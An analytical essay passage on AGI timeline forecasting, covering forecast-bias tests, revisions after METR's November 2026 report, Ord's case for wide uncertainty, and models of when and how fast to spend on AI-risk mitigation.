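Another test for bias doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 but is sure she will say 50% next month, after seeing the next round of models. Then she should say 50% today. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a short proof that an unbiased probability must be one.

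An unbiased forecast can move in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next ten months, or 10% in all. After one month without it, the probability falls to 9 in 99, or 9.1%, and the next quiet month lowers it again. The forecast is unbiased even though the forecaster knows it will probably fall, because in the first month the 99% chance of a small fall balances the 1% chance of a jump to 100%.

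Dates can drift earlier for a similar reason. Suppose a forecaster's average date for AGI is 2037. He thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will keep improving over the next year, which would move his date to 2034, and a 20% chance that it will stall, which would move it to 2049. The weighted average of those two dates is 2037, so he is unbiased. If he faced the same odds each year, he would have a 41% chance of moving his date earlier four years in a row. Someone equally likely to move either way would have a 6% chance.

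A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign, not proof. Published dates are also usually medians, which don't have to follow the rule exactly. The test works best for a forecaster who has revised many times in response to unrelated news.

### Metaculus and the crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into a community estimate. Under its demanding definition, an AGI must withstand questioning by people trying to show that it is a machine, and have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the community's estimated date for such a system moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a single year in the early 2020s.

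A fall of more than 25 years suggests that the earlier date was badly wrong, but one revision can't show that the direction was predictable. If the community had still been reacting too slowly, its date should have kept falling. In July 2026 the community's date on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, only a year earlier than the date after the big fall, and it had moved in both directions in between.

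The company FutureSearch tracked revisions by a wider group of forecasters. Most moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Over the following year many moved them later, including the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Then everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. These reversals are evidence against a constant bias. But shared news and herding can move forecasters together, so twenty matching revisions provide much less evidence than twenty independent observations would.

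### The AI Futures Project changes direction

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have revised their AGI timelines in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then back to the end of 2030 by the start of 2026. Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, partly because the group found mistakes in its model. Both medians have moved earlier in every update since.

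| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last row covers a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that has one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's current forecast for this milestone is earlier than its April forecast for an Automated Coder.

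Much of the April revision came from measurements showing that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. But the AI Futures Project also reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. A forecaster's wishes could affect the forecast date through this kind of judgement. The group is open about relying on judgement, and says in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its overall views are only partly based on its models.

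In August the forecasters admitted they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model first. Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs to all three.

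The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted progress too early. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The forecasters who expected the fastest progress had therefore overestimated it, although most others had predicted too little.

### The November 2026 forecasts

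In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the supporting detail.

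Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They responded with several new forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that show the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
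| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All of the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. They also couldn't settle why their earlier model had been wrong, which should limit our confidence in the first row of the table, since it comes from the same model.

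Other forecasters moved the same way. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. If he is right, those forecasters failed the revision test because they could have predicted which way the report would move them, though this is much easier to say after the report than before it.

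The economist Karthik Tadepalli made nearly the opposite complaint. He had at first largely agreed with METR, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric" and too large. Among other evidence, he disputes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

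Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain a good part of the acceleration. Progress could still have roughly doubled, but the cause affects what to expect next. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better AI should speed up progress further, whereas a company can't keep increasing its spending on computing so fast forever. His other main objection is that METR studied only AI research. A system that surpasses every AI researcher might still need years of data from other fields to surpass the experts in them, so the report is much better evidence about a Superhuman AI Researcher than about Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

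### Which way to correct a forecast

Since 2022, experts, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Adding a few years to every AI forecast to correct for the planning fallacy would therefore probably have made most forecasters less accurate.

Company leaders are the exception, and they are also predicting their own projects, which is where the planning fallacy applies. Todd's rule that "six months" means six to eighteen months works like a rough version of Flyvbjerg's uplift, multiplying the predicted wait by one to three. If an executive says in December 2026 that AGI is two years away, the rule gives a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer waits or for AGI.

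Subtracting years from everyone else's forecasts would be just as risky. Most of the scored questions are about benchmarks and revenue, and a forecaster could predict dates that are too late for all of them and still predict transformative AI too early. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. The forecasters who underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics were right that the economy would change little, and several definitions of transformative AI depend on the economy.

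The record is also short and covers a single boom. Investment in computing and a few advances in training caused nearly all the surprises since 2022, so dozens of scored questions may amount to only two or three independent tests. Scoring AI's pioneers in 1973 would have shown the opposite error, because they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

Forecasters have also learned from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates much earlier. Subtracting more years from a November 2026 forecast because 2022 forecasts were too late would count the same evidence twice. A wider interval is easier to justify, since Carlini found overconfidence on both sides and November's news was very unlikely even under the AI Futures Project's fastest model.

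## Deciding whether to act before the date is known

A forecaster who takes this record seriously ends up with a wide interval, which is honest but hard to plan around. Many decisions about AI don't need a precise date, though. They depend on whether the chance of early arrival is above some level, and people who disagree by decades about the date can still agree on that.

### Why Ord wants a wide distribution

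In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is itself a reason for a wide distribution of possible dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who puts a narrow range around one of these dates must believe that the other expert is almost certainly wrong. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time.

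Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are usually wide. When Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Ord's distribution is for the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. The median is 2038, the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and the chance of arrival within five years is about 1 in 5. In July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the median was still 2038, but that arrival within nine months was possible. One of Ord's reasons for expecting a longer wait is that even an extraordinarily intelligent system would start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. Ord guesses that catching up could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

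Expert disagreement is a weaker argument for a wide distribution if the experts are forecasting different things, as Amodei and Erdil were. Ord also gave these figures before METR's November report. But the report did not end the disagreement, so Ord's case for a wide distribution has held up better than the case for any particular median.

Ord warns against treating a wide distribution as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

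The other misuse is to wait until the experts agree before acting. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible. Waiting does bring some evidence, since METR's report changed several forecasts within days. But the experts still disagree, and Karthik Tadepalli didn't expect superintelligence in 2027 even after reading the report.

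### Treating uncertainty as safety

Some people take uncertainty as a reason not to worry. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes them as reasoning that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He says people made this mistake about AI timelines for years, when they correctly believed that nobody knew when AGI would come but concluded that it must be a long way off.

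Greater uncertainty about the date often makes early arrival more likely. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2040. One has an 80% interval of 2036 to 2046, so she gives less than a 10% chance of arrival before 2036, and probably far less before 2030. The other has an 80% interval of 2029 to 2090, so he gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2029. He has more reason to prepare now, although he is less sure of the date.

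Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could have foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander considered three ways to make this into a better argument:

- Inventions almost never wipe out humanity, so the chance that AI will is very low. Alexander replied that someone could just as well use the reference class of more intelligent species replacing less intelligent ones, where the base rate looks close to 100%.
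- Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so it deserves a small share of the probability. But the outcomes on such a list aren't equally likely, and anyone can make extinction look unlikely by adding more items.
- Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so we should assume that it isn't. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Alexander recalls, people took a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a sign that it didn't happen.

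Alexander's rule is that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Like counting outcomes, this rule has the problem that the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. A person who knows nothing about AI would give a probability of 50% to "before 2040" if the only alternative is "2040 or later", but perhaps a third if the alternatives are "the 2040s" and "2050 or later".

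There is a better argument for Cowen's side that Alexander doesn't consider. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can be confident that a particular safety measure will help, and some measures may do harm. That is a good reason to prefer measures that would be useful in many futures, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will turn out fine without them.

### An example with two periods

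An invented example shows how low the chance of early arrival must be for waiting to make sense. A funder can pay for a safety project now or in a few years. Paying now costs 1 unit and yields 10 whenever AI arrives. Waiting lowers the cost to 0.8, perhaps because better tools will be available, but the project then yields 10 only if AI arrives late. If AI arrives early, a funder who waited gains nothing, though they also haven't spent the 0.8.

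Acting now is worth 10 − 1 = 9 in either case. Waiting is worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 if AI arrives late and 0 if it arrives early. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected value of waiting is 9.2 × (1 − *p*). The two options are equal when 1 − *p* = 9 ÷ 9.2, which makes *p* about 2.2%. If *p* is higher than that, the funder should act now. The threshold is low because waiting saves only 0.2 if AI arrives late and loses 9 if it arrives early.

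The funder might instead expect to learn a lot by waiting. If later work would yield 15, waiting is worth 14.2 × (1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to about 37%.

| Yield of later work | Act now if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 11 | 11.8% |
| 12 | 19.6% |
| 15 | 36.6% |
| 20 | 53.1% |

If later work would be 10% better, the threshold rises more than fivefold. So funders who spend months refining a timeline but only a few minutes guessing how much better later work would be are probably dividing their time badly.

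Whether an action is early depends on its lead time, which is how long it takes to have an effect. A ministry that could put a measure in place within a month can wait for a warning, provided that one comes, but if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, governments may have to start before there is any warning.

Suppose the project takes five years, and the funder can start it now or in five years. On Ord's figures, there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, in which case even a project started now would finish too late. If we draw a straight line from that point to Ord's median of 2038, the chance of arrival within ten years is about 41%. Starting now costs 1 and yields 10 if AI takes more than five years, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A funder who waits pays the later cost of 0.8 only if AI hasn't arrived in the first five years, and benefits only if it takes more than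 ten. If the yield is still 10, waiting is worth 0.59 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.2, so starting now is better. Waiting is better only if the later work would yield more than about 13.

This choice is all or nothing, but a real funder can spend some money now and keep the rest. The next section covers that option.

### When the dispute over dates doesn't matter

A biased forecast can do harm here only if the bias puts it on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose "early" means within about three years. Ord gives that a 10% chance. Lifland and colleagues give between 35% and 65% for a similar milestone before 2028, so their figures for three years must be at least as high. If the threshold is 2.2%, all of them should act now, whichever of them is right and even if some have been reasoning towards a date they like. Only someone close to Davidson's lowest estimate, a 1% chance by 2036 that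 takes no account of what AI can do, would wait.

If the threshold is 37%, Ord should wait and the most confident of Lifland's group should act, so the dispute matters and the forecasts are worth checking for bias. The size of the error matters too, because small biases near the threshold change many decisions but do little damage. With a later yield of 15, suppose the funder ought to believe 35% but has been persuaded of 40%. The funder acts now and gets 9, when waiting was worth about 9.2. If the right figure was 10% and an alarming forecast raised it to 60%, waiting was worth 12.8 and the funder loses almost 4 by acting now.

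Wishful thinking can also bias the estimates of costs and yields. A politician who dislikes regulation and can no longer defend a late date may say that regulators will understand AI far better in five years. That amounts to raising the later yield from 10 to 15, and it justifies delay as well as a late date would. As with reference classes, people should write down how much better they expect later work to be before they see what their estimate implies.

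### Early arrival or slow projects?

People who accept a wide distribution of possible arrival dates still disagree about which part of it to prepare for. The case for focusing on early arrival is that few people are preparing for it, so each extra person makes more difference, and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher because institutions would have less time to react. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that this work has special advantages, including being more concrete.

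In Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that this case leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover. They define leverage as the expected impact of an effort if AI arrives at a given time. For someone trying to prevent a takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a handful of people would have seized power anyway.

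MacAskill and Taylor each estimated that second factor for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in power, and avoiding later failures of collective judgement. A product of 1 would mean all four were certain.

| Full automation of AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
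|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| By end of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| By end of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both scored 2035 highest. They thought that sudden progress in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. To be as valuable as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more by Taylor's figures, or 54% more by MacAskill's. For example, a cut of 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as a cut of about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

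Leverage doesn't account for how likely each date is. The requirement doubles to roughly 2.6 to 3.1 points if 2027 is half as likely as 2035, and falls below 0.8 points if 2027 is twice as likely.

MacAskill and Taylor concluded that the best arrival date to plan for depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well do the most good by preparing for early arrival. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045. Forethought warns that the same exercise on a different day could have put 2027 first, but the distinction between researchers and funders doesn't depend on small differences in the numbers.

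Ord thinks that people working on AI risk undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field, building a movement or writing a book. Some of these projects compound. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has attracted more than 10,000 people since Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009. A book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Ord therefore regrets once assuming there was no time to write another book.

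The examples are successes, and most new movements don't attract 10,000 members, so someone deciding whether to found one should use the reference class of all such attempts. The dispute over timelines does matter for slow projects, because the 80% depends heavily on the date. If the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years is 65%, the book keeps only 35% of its value and would need to be almost three times as good as a quick project that was sure to finish in time. With Ord's figure, it would need to be only 1.25 times as good.

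AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work today over slower projects. Even so, Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

Ord proposes that people specialise. One researcher can prepare for transformative AI in 2027 while another trains students who will be useful in 2040, as long as they don't all plan for the same date. Ord believes governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while the AI safety community may be doing too much, but admits nobody can see the community's full range of work. That makes it hard for a newcomer to tell which kind of work is scarce.

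### The cost of a false alarm

The two-period example assumes that acting now does no harm if AI turns out to be late. Jack Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), explains why that is often untrue. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current American presidential term, but worried about basing policy on that belief. The policies Clark had recommended until then were "no regret" actions, which help whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2040:

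- independent organisations that measure what AI can do
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and electricity
- better security at leading AI companies

Clark doubted that the weaker measures would be enough if transformative AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, but the stronger ones could backfire if it didn't. Extreme security would slow a company down and make its employees miserable, and the company might later abandon it. A law requiring outside tests before each release would add delay and could provoke a backlash, as a California AI safety bill did in 2024. Dramatic demonstrations of misuse could lead policymakers to ignore later warnings if the harm never came, or could inspire someone to attempt the misuse if it was possible.

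Suppose that, in the example, acting now causes extra harm of 5 if AI arrives late. Acting now is then worth 9 if AI is early and 4 if it is late. With a later yield of 10, the threshold rises from 2.2% to about 37%, the same as when waiting improved the yield by 5. If the extra harm is only 1, the threshold is about 12%. A "no regret" action is one where this harm is close to zero, so a very small chance of early arrival can justify it.

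Clark's list deserves some scrutiny because Anthropic would have to undergo the mandatory tests and would benefit from more chips and electricity. More chips could also bring transformative AI sooner, which someone worried about early arrival might deeply regret. Clark's categories may still be right, but a person with different interests might sort the policies differently.

Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes quietly, because so many took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Giving a probability with the year may help only a little, because Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they are entitled to start complaining. The loss of credibility would do the most harm if it came just before the warnings proved true.

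A government that believes superintelligence is close may decide to regulate it or to build it first. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames people who said AGI was imminent for encouraging Washington to race. When Amodei resisted letting the American military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". Predictions of imminent AGI could plausibly encourage a race, but this case is weak evidence that they do, because armed forces want surveillance and drones regardless of such predictions.

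A hasty policy may look sensible if transformative AI arrives in 2027 but make things worse if it arrives in 2035. Ord's example is America's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These may slow Chinese AI for a few years, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had about 13 years to build one and may be ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this when it drafted the rules but was focused on shorter timelines.

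Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single policies avoid both problems, which is another argument for spreading effort across several.

### Resilience as a hedge

Resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, may pass both halves of the test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's model safe or keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands can't be the only protection, because somebody will still have an unsafe model. Hospitals, banks and power grids will have to cope with any harm it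 causes.

Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how quickly its effects are felt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They ask how institutions could safely reform such bottlenecks, whereas others treat the bottlenecks as settling the argument. Their position doesn't depend on AGI arriving late, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, though, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

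Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because much of it is useful regardless of when transformative AI arrives. A power company that trains staff to run the grid without AI is better protected against a superhuman hacker in 2028, an ordinary software failure in 2035 and a storm next winter. The need for resilience already exists. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. In the two-period example, work like this yields benefits even if transformative AI never arrives, and causes little harm if the alarm is false.

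It is less clear whether resilience is still the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* supports the claim, contrasting detailed plans for building and aligning advanced AI with the lack of discussion about preparing society to absorb it. But Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The money may not be spent well, and the label could cover almost anything. Kapoor and colleagues were also announcing a new research organisation devoted partly to resilience, so they have an incentive to see it as neglected.

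A more serious objection is that resilience may be too slow or too weak for the earliest and most dangerous cases. Reforming an institution can take a decade. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Backup systems for the power grid would do little to help in that situation. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

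A pause differs from the other options because it could delay the date, which would give slow projects such as institutional reform more time to work. But it can also backfire, and Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, accepts that companies and governments might keep accumulating computing power during it, then race as soon as it ended. Kapoor and colleagues include both alignment and resilience in their portfolio. That seems right, because a power grid that can survive a cyberattack is worth having on any timeline but can't make a misaligned AI safe.

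## Deciding how fast to spend on mitigation

Funders who can spread their money over several years have to decide how much to spend in each. Money they keep will grow, and at a return of 8.5% a year after inflation, $100 million doubles in about eight and a half years. Research they fund early can grow too, since someone who starts work in 2026 may be training others by 2029, and solving one problem can let researchers start on several more.

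The decision depends on more than these two growth rates. Funders pick the best projects first, so spending has diminishing returns, and a steady budget usually buys more than one huge payment. Money left unspent when AGI arrives may also be worthless, either because nobody is left to spend it or because AGI has made everything it would have bought almost free.

### Buying research and influence before AGI arrives

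*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this trade-off for a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. For each future year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance that it goes well if it does. A year with a 10% chance of arrival and a 30% chance of success adds 3 percentage points. The model discounts later successes by 2% a year, mainly because other catastrophes might come first, and adds up the results. Users supply their timeline as two points, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the model fits a curve to them.

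The chance of success depends on two stocks that the funder builds up, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws. The table gives Cook's guessed values for each.

| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth from doubling a year's spending | 23% | 15% |
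| How fast the stock loses its value | About 3% a year | Half in 2.8 years |
| Extra growth per dollar if the funder already has twice as much | None | 23% |

The first row shows why the funder can't save everything and buy research at the last moment. Spending $80 million in one year produces only 1.9 times as much research as spending $10 million, while spreading the $80 million evenly over eight years produces eight times as much, not accounting for research that goes out of date.

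It is harder to decide when to buy influence. Influence fades quickly, which is a reason to buy it shortly before AGI arrives, but competition makes it more expensive over time, which is a reason to buy it sooner. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

More research and influence raise the chance of success slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The next table shows roughly the average share of capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. AGI that arrived in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

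| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders actually spend 3% or less. The S-shaped curve probably explains why the results in the hard row vary so much. If AGI is close, only a large effort now can reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow and reach that part later.

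These rates are less drastic than they look, because Cook assumed that capital was growing by 20% a year and that this growth would slow towards 8.5%. A fund that grows by 20% and spends 12% still gets bigger. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

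The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A month after publication, Cook reran it with a range of values for nearly every input. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The 35% figure therefore applies only to someone who is confident both that AGI will come early and that making it safe is hard.

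Users can also add a late warning, or "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and rushes to spend what they can. The measure of success rose by 36% with a six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10% of their money, and by 56% with a year's warning in which they could spend 20%. Surprisingly, expecting a warning favored spending more beforehand, probably because last-minute money goes further if the funder already has good researchers and contacts. Real warnings are less clear than this one, as the disagreement over METR's November report showed.

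### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower spending rates. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hadn't arrived. With a median a century away, it was zero for 50 years and then about 1%.

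The biggest difference is the value of leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing from it, whereas Dickens's funder can spend it on other good things if AGI turns out to be friendly. Dickens's funder tries to maximise the benefit from this later spending, which is zero if everyone dies, but spending on safety leaves less money for it. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it at once. He changed this because he thought a funder who can buy only safety research should obviously spend a lot on it.

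Dickens measures the benefit of leftover money by its logarithm, which makes the answer depend on the unit. Suppose $1 billion would be left over, and the funder could spend half of it to make survival 4% more likely than before. If we count in dollars, the logarithm falls by about 3%, from 20.7 to 20.0, so the funder should spend the money. If we count in millions of dollars, it falls by 10%, from 6.9 to 6.2, so the funder should keep it. Unless there is a good reason to choose one unit, the 5% figure is less reliable than it seems.

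Other assumptions widen the gap between the models. Dickens assumes funders can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by spending it in large lumps. His funder earns a market return, while capital in Cook's model initially grows by 20% a year. When Cook and Corlouer tried growth of 5%, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending. Dickens's funder also makes only one decision per decade, so AGI in two years and AGI in nine are equivalent in his model.

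For a fund that exists only to reduce AI risk, Cook and Corlouer's treatment of leftover money seems more accurate. A donor who also cares about global health has other uses for the money, and should spend more slowly on AI. But both models favor faster spending than was typical. Dickens thought it more likely than not that the best spending rate was higher than the rate at the time among funders concerned with the long-term future.

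In a reply to a comment, Dickens tried applying the model to people instead of money. He assumed that the workforce was at 1% of the necessary size, that recruitment and training could expand it by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050. Given that median date, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before anyone following the plan has done any safety research. Cook and Corlouer found that betting on late arrival like this was only occasionally worthwhile for someone who expected AGI soon.

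### What a better timeline is worth

Cook later used the research and influence model to estimate how much funders gain from having the right timeline. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). The table shows the discounted chance of success for the best plan under each timeline, assuming medium difficulty.

| | Short timeline is right | Medium timeline is right |
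|---|---|---|
| Plan for the short timeline | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Plan for the medium timeline | 17.8% | 17.2% |

A funder who was almost certain of the medium timeline, and becomes almost certain of the short one, can raise the chance of success from 17.8% to 21.3%, a gain of 20%. A funder who moves the other way gains 35%. (Cook's summary gives a 40% gain for moving from medium to short and 20% for the reverse. But the worked figures and the rest of the analysis give the larger gain to the funder who had wrongly expected AGI soon, so the summary appears to have swapped the two.)

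We can use the same figures to estimate how much a biased forecast matters. Someone who is sure of the short timeline when the medium one is right loses 4.5 percentage points, presumably because they have spent most of the money long before 2039. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses 3.5 points.

As in the two-period example, smaller biases do much less harm. If these were the only two plans, a funder should choose the early one when the short timeline is more than about 56% likely. If the evidence supports 50% but wishful thinking raises the funder's estimate to 60%, the funder picks the wrong plan and loses half a percentage point. If the evidence supports 10% and the funder is nearly certain of the short timeline, the loss is 3.7 points. A funder can also choose a plan between these two, which further reduces the loss from small errors. Cook found almost no gain from changes in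 belief of less than 10 percentage points, and very little from moving between 40% and 60%.

The serious mistake is to be nearly certain of the wrong date, and a wide distribution like Ord's protects well against it. In 2022, a biased timeline hardly affected the immediate decision, because even on the medium timeline funders should have been spending faster than they were managing to.

### How much should a society spend?

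These funders start with a fixed amount of capital. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asks how much of its income a whole society should spend on mitigation, assuming that people care only about their own lives. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

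In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending on mitigation can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation in each of the ten years. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP per year |
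|---|---|
| Risk comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
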